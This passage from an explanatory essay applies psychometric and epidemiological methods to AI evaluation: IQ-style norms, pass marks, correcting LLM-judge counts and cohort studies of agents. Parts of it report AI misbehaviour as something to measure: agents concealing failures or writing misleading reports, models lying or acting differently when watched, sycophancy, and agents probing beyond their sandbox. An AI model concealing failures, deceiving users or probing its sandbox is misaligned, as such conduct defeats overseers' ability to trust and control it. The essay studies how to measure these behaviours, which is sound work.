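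Finally, estimating a and b takes many test-takers. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) points out that exam boards calibrate a fairly small set of items on a large population, while AI researchers may have tens of thousands of items and only tens or hundreds of models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the models are few or clustered. Selecting the items with the best estimates makes this worse, because some of those estimates are good by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated item parameters for AdvBench, a safety benchmark, on half of their models and picked the 25 most discriminating items. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. A correction that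 pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

### Norms and the wrong reference group

People can compare a score with a population or with a standard. An IQ of 115 means that someone did better than about 84% of people of the same age. A driving test uses a standard, so a candidate passes or fails regardless of how well others drive.

A percentile can change a great deal with the choice of comparison group. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this percentile was relative to people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many were retaking it after failing in July, so their scores were unusually low. Martínez estimated the percentile of the same score, 298 out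 of 400, in other groups.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row is the most relevant for a client who wants to know how GPT-4 compares with practising lawyers. The pass mark does not depend on any of these groups. Illinois requires 266 points, so GPT-4 would have passed if its score was correct. Martínez also had doubts about how the essays were graded.

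### Who is the test-taker?

To set norms for AI systems, researchers would have to decide what counts as one test-taker. Truong and Koyejo observe that on agent benchmarks the subject is usually a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, plans its search and handles errors. An ability estimated from such results partly reflects the scaffold. A personality score may describe a persona rather than the model, since one capable model can answer as many different characters. A running agent that keeps notes and learns from its work may change between two tests, so researchers may have to follow it over time, as epidemiologists follow a cohort.

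The right unit to test depends on the claim. A hospital should test the model with the prompt, tools and settings it will use, while a researcher comparing two training methods should keep the scaffold the same. A model's name may not identify it, because a provider can change which model runs under that name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers from 16 online services and compared them with earlier records. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models, and two differently named services appeared to be running the same model.

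The population is harder to define. Psychologists who norm an intelligence test draw a sample that represents a country by age, sex, education and region. Public lists of models do not represent a population in this way, since anyone can upload a slightly altered copy. Suppose a model beats 600 of the 1,000 on a list. If someone uploads 1,000 variants of a weaker model, the original model now beats 1,600 of 2,000, and its percentile rises from 60 to 80 although it has not changed. The study by Li and colleagues included 321 models from the Mixtral family alone. Counting each family once would reduce the problem. Weighting models by how much people use them would instead measure how a model compares with those users ordinarily encounter.

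Norms also go out of date. Through much of the twentieth century, people's performance on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade, so someone who scored 100 against 20-year-old norms would have scored about 94 against new ones. Publishers therefore renew the norms, as they did for the main Wechsler test for adults in 1981, 1997, 2008 and 2024. Norms for AI models would be outdated within months. An index tied to two named models, like Epoch AI's, avoids this because its reference points stay fixed. It measures how far a model is from those two, but calculating a percentile would still require a dated list of competitors.

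### Comparing models with people

Developers often use human performance as the reference, but "human level" depends on which humans. The 2020 paper that introduced MMLU reports that crowdworkers answered 34.5% of the questions correctly and estimates that experts would answer about 90% correctly. A model that scores 70% is therefore far above the crowdworkers but far below the estimate for experts. That estimate is partly a guess, based on how top candidates did in the exams that supplied some of the questions.

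Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in a 2025 position paper and argued that such baselines need more rigour. Costa draws on this work and recommends that testers define the participants and their expertise, give people and models matching tools and time, keep repeated observations, and report uncertainty and exclusions. Matching is difficult because what counts as fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Banning web search for both sides suits a comparison of knowledge, but an employer wants to know how a lawyer and a model compare when both have the same legal database.

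Baselines from small samples are also imprecise. If ten experts average 65% on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the average of such experts runs from about 54% to 76%. A model's score of 70% therefore does not show that it outperforms such experts on average. Even a higher score would not make the model a substitute for an expert if it made kinds of mistakes that experts rarely make.

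### Setting a pass mark

Licensing boards often set pass marks by the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent to practise. For each question, every expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for all the questions. If three experts estimate 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a question, it adds 0.7 to the pass mark. If the averages for 50 questions add up to 34.5, the pass mark is 34.5 out of 50, or 69%. Panels usually revise their estimates after discussing them and seeing how real candidates did.

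The pass mark depends on the panel. If ten experts' individual estimates imply pass marks with a standard deviation of three questions, the standard error of their average is 3/√10, or about one question, so another panel could easily set the mark a question or two higher or lower. The method also relies on the experts' knowledge of borderline candidates, and an experienced examiner of nurses has met many of them.

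AI developers' safety frameworks contain thresholds similar to pass marks, except that reaching one triggers precautions. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has a threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. To turn this threshold into a test score, experts would have to imagine a model that is only just capable of giving that help and estimate how it would do on each task. Few have seen such a model in use, so their estimates would be much less trustworthy than an examiner's. Experiments in which novices attempt safe versions of the relevant work with and without a model would provide better evidence. Developers could then look for the test score above which models begin to make a difference.

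A defensible threshold would therefore need a written account of which users and which harm it concerns, how the developer connected the score with that harm, and how much the experts disagreed. The developer should set the threshold before seeing the new model's results, and test the model with the best tools and prompts that a determined user could find. The threshold also needs a margin for error. Suppose the evidence puts the danger point at a score of 60 and the standard error of measurement is 4. If precautions begin only at 60, a model exactly at the danger point has an even chance of scoring too low to trigger them. Starting them at 60 − 1.645 × 4, or about 53, reduces that chance to 5%. The lower mark will also subject some harmless models to precautions. Statistical methods can't determine how much of that to accept, because the answer depends on how bad each kind of error would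 be. The margin doesn't cover systematic errors, such as those caused by weak prompts that make every model look less capable than it is.

### Rankings without measurement

In the textbook *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt concedes that benchmarks often fail as measurements, but argues that their rankings hold up even when their scores don't. His main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019 by closely following the original procedure, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Salaudeen and Hardt later built a dataset with very different images and labels and trained well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked the same as on ImageNet, so a researcher who had used ImageNet only to choose the better design would have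 chosen correctly.

Li and colleagues' results offer some support. Accuracy and estimated ability correlated at 0.99 on a mathematics benchmark and at 0.96 on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues stress that 23% to 31% of models moved by more than ten places when ranked by estimated ability instead of accuracy, but ten places is a small move in a list of more than 3,000.

Rankings of language models are less consistent across benchmarks, as the disagreement between safety tests showed. Hardt and others attribute much of this inconsistency to unequal preparation for the tests, but equalizing preparation through extra training would not help a customer who has to choose between models as released. Safety rankings also depend more on what the test measures. A ranking by refusal rate could be perfectly reproducible and still put a model that refuses harmless medical questions at the top.

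Even a correct ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. If the safest of ten agents conceals 3% of its failures and the next one 4%, they rank the same as they would at 30% and 40%, but a firm might reasonably deploy agents with the lower rates and reject those with the higher ones. Hardt's argument therefore works for choosing between designs, where the best available option is enough. A capability threshold concerns an absolute level, and all the agents could become dangerous together without any change in their ranking.

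## Counting cases with an imperfect detector

A firm that will deploy an agent only if it conceals fewer than 5% of its failures has to count concealed failures. A million transcripts are too many for people to read, so developers usually use an LLM judge, which misses some concealed failures and flags some transcripts that contain none. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use a cheap screening test to estimate how common a disease is. They define what counts as a case, measure the test's false positive and false negative rates, and use those rates to correct the count.

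### What counts as a case

A case definition is the written rule for what counts as a case. *Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy validation study* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2011) sets out such rules for deaths in hospitals in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. Its strictest rule for a fatal heart attack requires evidence from the three months before death, such as changes on an electrocardiogram. A looser rule accepts a sudden death within six hours of the first shock and chest pain, if a physician witnessed it. Suppose a hospital suspects a heart attack in 100 deaths, of which 60 meet the strictest rule and another 15 meet only the looser one. The count is 60 under the strictest rule, 75 if meeting either rule is enough, and 100 if suspicion is enough.

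Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also needs a rule for what counts as a case. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, and each time the user objects without giving a reason. In 40 conversations the model adopts the user's wrong answer. In another 70 it says it is no longer sure, and in 150 more it apologises but keeps its answer. The rate of sycophancy is 4%, 11% or 26%, depending on which of these responses count. Any of the three rules could be reasonable, but two developers who use different ones cannot compare their rates.

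A case definition must also account for what the user asked for. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, questioned six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then pressured them in various ways. A response counted as a case if it made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. But one of the prompts allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so a model that made up a plot could simply have been following instructions. Crayton therefore did not attribute the difference between that prompt and the others to pressure.

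### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of true cases a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Zhu's lenient judge of science answers had a sensitivity of 99.9% for the claims it looked for, but a specificity of only 89.6%.

Someone who receives a flag wants to know its predictive value, the share of flagged items that are true cases. That share depends on how common cases are. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.985. If 500 of 1,000 transcripts are cases, it flags 400 of them and about eight non-cases, so 98% of its flags are right. If only 64 of 10,000 transcripts are cases, it flags 51 of them and 149 non-cases, and the predictive value falls to about 25%.

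A predictive value measured on one sample is therefore a poor guide to the predictive value on another. For one of Crayton's prompts, the predictive value was 67% in a sample chosen to include many difficult responses and 96% in a balanced sample. Prevalence is probably only part of the reason, because the difficult responses may also have caused more errors.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction for screening tests in 1978. Flags come from cases that the test catches and from non-cases that it flags by mistake:

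apparent rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the prevalence gives the estimator:

true prevalence = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the rate that false alarms would produce if there were no cases. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags cases and non-cases equally often.

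Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts (2%). The estimated number of true cases depends almost entirely on the judge's specificity.

| Specificity | True prevalence | Cases in 10,000 | Correct flags out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.985 | 0.64% | 64 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 1.27% | 127 | 101 |

A difference of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimate from no misbehaviour to misbehaviour in more than one transcript in 80. Sensitivity matters much less here. In the middle row, raising it from 0.60 to 0.90 would lower the estimate only from 0.85% to 0.56%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the general result that the relative error from false positives grows in proportion to the false-positive rate divided by the prevalence, while the relative error from missed cases stays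 the same however rare the behaviour is.

Few developers could estimate specificity that precisely. Estimating a specificity of about 0.985 to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would require people to label roughly 2,300 transcripts that are not cases. With 200 such transcripts, the margin is about 1.7 points, and the true prevalence could be between zero and about 2.5%.

### Correcting the scores of LLM judges

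*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed this correction for benchmark scores, where a "case" is a correct answer. Its main example is a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 20% would score 42%, and one with 50% would score 60%, so a 30-point improvement would look like 18 points. When true accuracy is above 75%, the judge understates it.

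The confidence interval allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the flag rate. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, this interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values.

People who can label answers could also estimate the accuracy directly from those labels, without the judge. Lee and colleagues' formulas show that a judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well has to be correct at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

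Researchers have since used the correction with mixed success. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, estimated how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise the same criticism. Their judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and the corrected overlap between human reviewers was 3.1%. The formula implies a raw rate of about 5.8%, so nearly half of the apparent overlap was error. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for a film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, presents the corrected rates only as a check on its main results, which is sensible when an audit is small.

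### When one calibration serves two models

A developer can save money by measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this practice on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The differences below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

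| Subject and judge | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True difference | Raw difference | Corrected, shared calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

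Gemma was better at biology, but the corrected scores put it 22 or 33 points behind, with 95% intervals far from zero. The raw scores already favoured Qwen because the judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. If the correction uses the same specificity and the same J for both models, the specificity cancels out of the difference between them, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Dividing by a J of 0.382 or 0.528 therefore enlarged the error. As long as J is positive, a shared calibration cannot correct the sign of a difference.

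Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology, this would have clearly revealed the problem with a shared correction. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still showed Qwen ahead with high confidence when it had practically no lead. Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence, but the resulting intervals in biology were more than 90 points wide.

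The same thing can happen when researchers compare prompts. Crayton's automatic scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (a common summary of accuracy) of 0.916. But it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable responses under one prompt and 1 of 38 under another. On 300 matched sets of responses, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher under a prompt expressing certainty than under a neutral one. With reference labels from a second language model, the difference was 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Crayton had no human labels, so the reference labels may also be inaccurate.

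### A detector that stays silent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate meant to catch bad conversations flagged none of 100 test conversations, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as orders that went through without a clear confirmation.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator doesn't help when the gate flags nothing, because it then gives zero if specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing gives no information about the true rate without independent human data. More precisely, how much information it gives depends on its sensitivity. Zero flags in 100 conversations are compatible with a flag rate of up to 3.7%. If the gate catches 80% of bad conversations, at most about 5% of conversations are bad. If it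 catches 20%, the limit is about 18%, and if it catches none, there is no limit.

This gate could catch almost nothing, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that read the transcripts recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use those notes. The scoring form also had no category for errors in the order or its confirmation, so 113 of 114 notes about such errors were filed under "brand voice". A developer who sees a failure rate near zero should therefore run some known failures through the whole system, from transcript to final count, and check how many are counted.

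### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative to Rogan-Gladen doesn't require anyone to estimate sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the transcripts, and the average difference between their labels and the judge's corrects the judge's overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on all transcripts + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

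Suppose the judge flags 2% of a million transcripts. In a random sample of 5,000 transcripts, it flags 100, while people find 32 cases in the same sample. The correction is (32 − 100)/5,000, or −1.36 percentage points. Adding it to the judge's 2% gives an estimate of 0.64%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the rate human reviewers found in the sample and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. If the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of the full million transcripts, PPI++ lowers the estimate by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is larger for a better judge, and would be about a quarter here.

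Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Their formulas give these approximate margins for the rare behaviour, using 5,000 random labels and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.985.

| Method | Estimate with 95% margin |
|---|---|
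| Rogan-Gladen | 0.64% ± 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.64% ± 0.35 |
| Human labels alone | 0.64% ± 0.22 |
| PPI++ | 0.64% ± 0.20 |

Even with the judge's labels for a million transcripts, the best method improves very little on counting the cases in the human sample alone. The other two methods do worse than that count.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from transcripts other than the ones being measured. Suppose the developer takes its labels from a stress test in which 30% of transcripts are cases and the judge flags about 25%, which is 5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the 2% flagged in ordinary use and report 7%, about eleven times the true rate. Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.64%. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when prevalence changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the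 same. This is doubtful because the cases in a stress test may be more blatant than those in ordinary use, and the error rates of Fiedler's judges changed merely because a different model had written the answers. Labelling a random sample of the ordinary-use transcripts is safer when the developer is able to do so.

### How verbal autopsy was validated

All these corrections need gold labels. Epidemiologists have had to obtain them for verbal autopsy, which is used in countries where many people die without a doctor to certify the cause. An interviewer asks relatives about the dead person's symptoms, and a physician or a computer program infers the cause of death from the answers. Like an LLM judge, the program classifies an event from an incomplete account of it.

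Early validation studies compared verbal autopsy results with hospital records, which were often poor. According to *Performance of physician-certified verbal autopsies*, physicians in these studies assigned 0% to 95% of deaths correctly, depending on the cause. Murray and colleagues objected that such comparisons test one imperfect method against another and show only convergent validity. For their own study, a committee of physicians wrote criteria for 53 causes of adult death before anyone collected data, using laboratory results, scans and tissue samples where possible. Reviewers searched hospital records for deaths that met the criteria, and interviewers who did not know the cause then questioned the families.

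The study collected more than 12,000 interviews. The researchers could not find enough deaths that met the criteria for some causes, and others were too hard to tell apart, so the final adult list had 34 causes. They also built 500 pairs of training and test sets with different mixtures of causes. A program that did well only by guessing the most common causes would do badly when the mixture changed.

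Verbal autopsies are needed mostly for deaths at home, which may differ from deaths in hospital. Byass (2014), in *Usefulness of the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy*, asked how far data from large hospitals can serve the method in general. A later project, CHAMPS, investigates deaths of young children in seven countries with tissue samples, laboratory tests and a panel of experts. Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, used its results to check three programs. For newborns, the programs recognised 62% to 85% of deaths from prematurity but only 12% to 22% of those from sepsis and related infections. One program's sensitivity for these infections was 6% in South Africa and 31% in Kenya, so pooled error rates would give misleading estimates in both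 countries, much as a shared calibration did in Fiedler's comparison.

When there are several causes, the correction uses a table of how often each true cause receives each label. It then finds the proportions of causes that would produce the observed labels. Developers could use the same method to correct the counts from a judge that sorts agents' failures into types.

Much of this procedure would work for a coding agent. A session log can show whether the agent deleted a file without reporting it, so the log is the equivalent of a tissue sample. The developer would write the criteria first, label ordinary sessions as well as planted failures, and hide the judge's verdict from the labellers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which could have biased the labels towards it.

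### Gold labels for intent

A log can show that an agent's report was misleading, but not whether the agent meant to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to validate a detector of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

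One difficulty is telling a strategy from a habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise be responding to the name as a trigger, without trying to influence what Alice believes.

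Another problem is that role-play can be mistaken for lying. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and unflinching gaze, as in a novel. MASK counts this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise, so its false statements about itself may have been sincere in the relevant sense.

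None of the substitutes for gold labels fully solves these problems. A model's written reasoning sometimes states an intention to deceive, and Smith and colleagues judged that labels based on this reasoning were sound for the models of late 2025. But any deception the model doesn't write down is then labelled honest, and a detector validated on these labels may recognise only written-down deception. Training a model to lie may make lying a reflex, and researchers still have to establish what the trained model believes. Real incidents avoid the artificial setting but usually have several possible explanations. Agents are more promising than chatbots because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

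Murray and colleagues' graded criteria suggest a way to use this incomplete evidence. A strict level for deceptive reports could require that the log contradicts the report, that the agent states an aim to mislead in its reasoning, and that the agent reports honestly in an otherwise identical session where it learns that the user will check the log. A looser level could drop the requirement about reasoning. Comparing a detector's sensitivity at the two levels would show whether it depends on the agent writing down its intention. Even the looser level would miss an agent that deceives whether or not the user will check, and it would count an agent that has merely learned to be careful when someone is watching. To give customers a number they can rely on, a developer would have to define a case as a report that the log contradicts, and call the result a rate of misleading reports.

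## Rates, exposure and the burden of harm

A developer that has correctly counted its agent's misleading reports still needs to know how many opportunities the agent had to produce one. The count can rise only because customers use the agent more, as deletions did in the earlier example of the more cautious coding agent. Dividing the count by the number of tasks gives a rate. Epidemiologists call the denominator the exposure, or the amount of opportunity for the event to occur. For diseases, they often measure exposure in person-years, so following one person for ten years counts as much as following ten people for one year each.

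The right measure of exposure depends on the question. If 200,000 of a city's million residents use a chatbot and it gives 100 of them dangerous medical advice, the rate is 1 in 2,000 users but 1 in 10,000 residents. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot needs the first figure, and the city's health department needs the second. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) point out that most data on AI use come from the platforms and cover only active users. They compare this to studying smoking with data on cigarette buyers alone. A rate per user leaves out people who never use AI but are still affected by it, for example when an insurer's algorithm decides their claim.

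### Separating harm from use

Public lists of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, consist mostly of news reports and contain no measure of exposure. The number of entries can rise because AI systems do more harm per use, because people use them more, or because journalists pay more attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. In their framework, analysts first write a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period the question covers. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and classify the trend.

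| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The evidence for each quantity falls into one of four tiers. The best is an authoritative source that measures the quantity directly, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then expert judgment. In the fourth tier, the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree, and the analysts decline to give an estimate. Confidence in the classification depends on the weaker of the two tiers.

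Driverless cars in the United States are the best documented case. A federal agency recorded 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mileage was harder to establish because an industry association's totals implied about 57 million miles in 2024, but none covered all of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues therefore started from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, which put its cumulative mileage at about 170 million by the end of 2025. Waymo accounted for about 49% of the industry's miles and 68% of its incident reports. They used the average of these two shares to estimate that the whole industry had driven 300 million miles by then, 187 million of them in 2025. The number of incidents nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles.

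The averaging is a weak step because a company's share of incident reports equals its share of miles only if all companies have incidents equally often per mile, and the point of calculating a rate is to find out whether they do. Using only the 49% share would give about 234 million miles in 2025 and a rate of 4.4. Using only the 68% share would give 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5. The rate falls in both cases, so the classification as "mitigating" still holds, but the improvement could be from about a fifth to more than a half.

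Mengesha and colleagues asked how often American users who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts get a response that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because one entry covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and another covered a survey of harmful chatbot characters. Adding up such entries mixes single events with estimates for whole populations.

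Mengesha and colleagues instead extrapolated from figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT. They estimated that the relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million and those with a bad response from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. They calculated the harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's own estimates of how often its models respond badly, so the fall is not independent evidence that chatbots became safer. The method is also harder to apply to deliberate misuse. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks on financial firms or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report failed attempts.

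### Following agents as a cohort

Rates show how often something happens, and epidemiologists use cohort studies to find out what makes it more or less likely. They enrol a defined group of people who do not yet have a disease, record their habits over time, and compare how often people with different habits later fall ill. Because they record a person's habits before that person falls ill, the illness is less likely to have caused the habits. One analysis from the Nurses' Health Study, an American cohort, compared how often smokers and non-smokers had strokes among 118,539 women over eight years.

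In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) applied this design to AI agents. They gave 200 agents, built on nine models, the same 18 data-analysis tasks. They told the agents which files each task needed and that the other files in the folder were not part of it, but did not forbid opening them. They recorded "curiosity" when an agent opened an unneeded file in the folder, and "probing" when it went further, for example by looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine or trying something the system blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 task runs and probing in 18%.

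Agents that had already been curious in a task were more likely to go on to probe. After adjustment for the model, the task and the number of commands so far, their odds of probing were 1.96 times those of agents that had never been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). For rare events, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities, so if an agent had a 2% chance of probing at its next command, this ratio would raise it to about 3.8%. Jiang and Colditz estimate that, if the link is causal, preventing curiosity would prevent about 25% of the probing (5% to 38%). That would be the share if half of all probing followed curiosity and half of those cases would not have happened without it.

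They used a second cohort of 106 agents, on the same nine models and with 20 tasks each, to study whether checking the data before choosing a method was associated with accuracy. Checking included making sure that body-mass figures were in valid units. Agents checked in 76% of tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer in 30%. An agent that had checked one standard deviation more often in earlier tasks had 0.82 times the odds of failing the next one (interval 0.67 to 0.98). If checking causes the difference, getting every agent to check as often as the top quarter did would prevent about 7% of failures (interval 0% to 14%).

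The causal reading of the first cohort is doubtful because an agent that cannot find what it needs may search its own folder first and then look elsewhere. Being stuck would then cause both curiosity and probing, and hiding the extra files might only make the agent look outside its folder sooner. The adjustments do not account for this, and Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that unmeasured causes may remain.

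Researchers depend on cohorts to study smoking because they cannot assign people to smoke for decades. Jiang and Colditz argue that assigning behaviour to agents would not work either, since an agent instructed to be curious shows only obedience. But a developer could run an experiment without that instruction, by removing the unneeded files for a randomly chosen half of the agents and seeing whether those agents probe less. This would directly test the preventive measure Jiang and Colditz suggest, limiting the files an agent can open.

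The changes over time are also hard to interpret. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the other twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. Jiang and Colditz describe this as a change over the agents' working lives, but all agents did the tasks in the same order, so the later tasks may have offered less reason to open extra files. Giving each agent the tasks in a different order would separate the effect of experience from that of the tasks.

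### Agents as people and models as genes

Jiang and Colditz treat each agent as a person and its model as that person's genes. This helps the analysis because some models may be both more curious and more inclined to probe, and ignoring the model would make this look like an effect of curiosity. It is less clear that agents with the same model are different individuals. When two such agents did the same task in the second cohort, only one was right in 19% of pairs, which Jiang and Colditz take as a sign of real differences. Chance could also explain this result. If two identical agents each have a 10% chance of failing a task, exactly one will fail in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of pairs.

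Identical twins differ in lasting ways because they have led different lives. The agents carried a notebook from one task to the next, which is the obvious place for lasting differences to develop between agents with the same model. Researchers could test this by swapping two such agents' notebooks halfway through and seeing whether the habits move with the notebooks, an experiment that has no equivalent in twins.

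The comparison with genes also fails in ordinary use, because a provider can replace the model behind a running agent. Nine models are also a small sample. The intervals account for repeated observations of the same agent, but not for the possibility that the link between curiosity and probing varies from model to model. They therefore describe these nine models better than AI agents in general.

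### Adding up deaths and disabilities

Rates of different harms cannot be compared until someone decides how bad each harm is. Health researchers need such a comparison to decide, for example, whether migraine or malaria does more damage in a country. Their usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents one lost year of healthy life. As *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* explains, it has two components:

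DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

Researchers calculate the second component for a given year by multiplying the number of people with a condition by its disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Suppose a disease kills two people who would each have lived another 45 years, and 1,000 others spend the year with a condition weighted 0.1. The burden is 90 + 100, or 190 DALYs.

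The Global Burden of Disease study, the largest project of this kind, based its weights on surveys of the public in nine countries, including Bangladesh, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and on an open internet survey. According to *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*, respondents read about two hypothetical people and chose the healthier one. The researchers derived weights for 235 health states from these choices.

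Probit regression turns the choices into distances. It assumes that people judge each condition with some random error. If half the respondents consider the person with condition A healthier than the one with condition B, the two conditions are equally bad. If 84% do, B is worse by one standard deviation of the error in the comparison, and if 98% do, by about two. Like the ability scale in item response theory, the resulting scale has an arbitrary zero and unit.

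Researchers on the global study asked respondents to compare health programmes in order to fix the scale between full health and death. If preventing 10,000 cases of a condition seems as valuable as preventing 1,000 deaths, the condition has a weight of about 0.1. People find such questions difficult. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* reports that repeated paired comparisons gave substantially the same answers, but its researchers took the anchors for their scale from the global study, partly because earlier web surveys had produced poor answers to the programme questions. The Dutch weights therefore depend on how other populations weighed illness against death.

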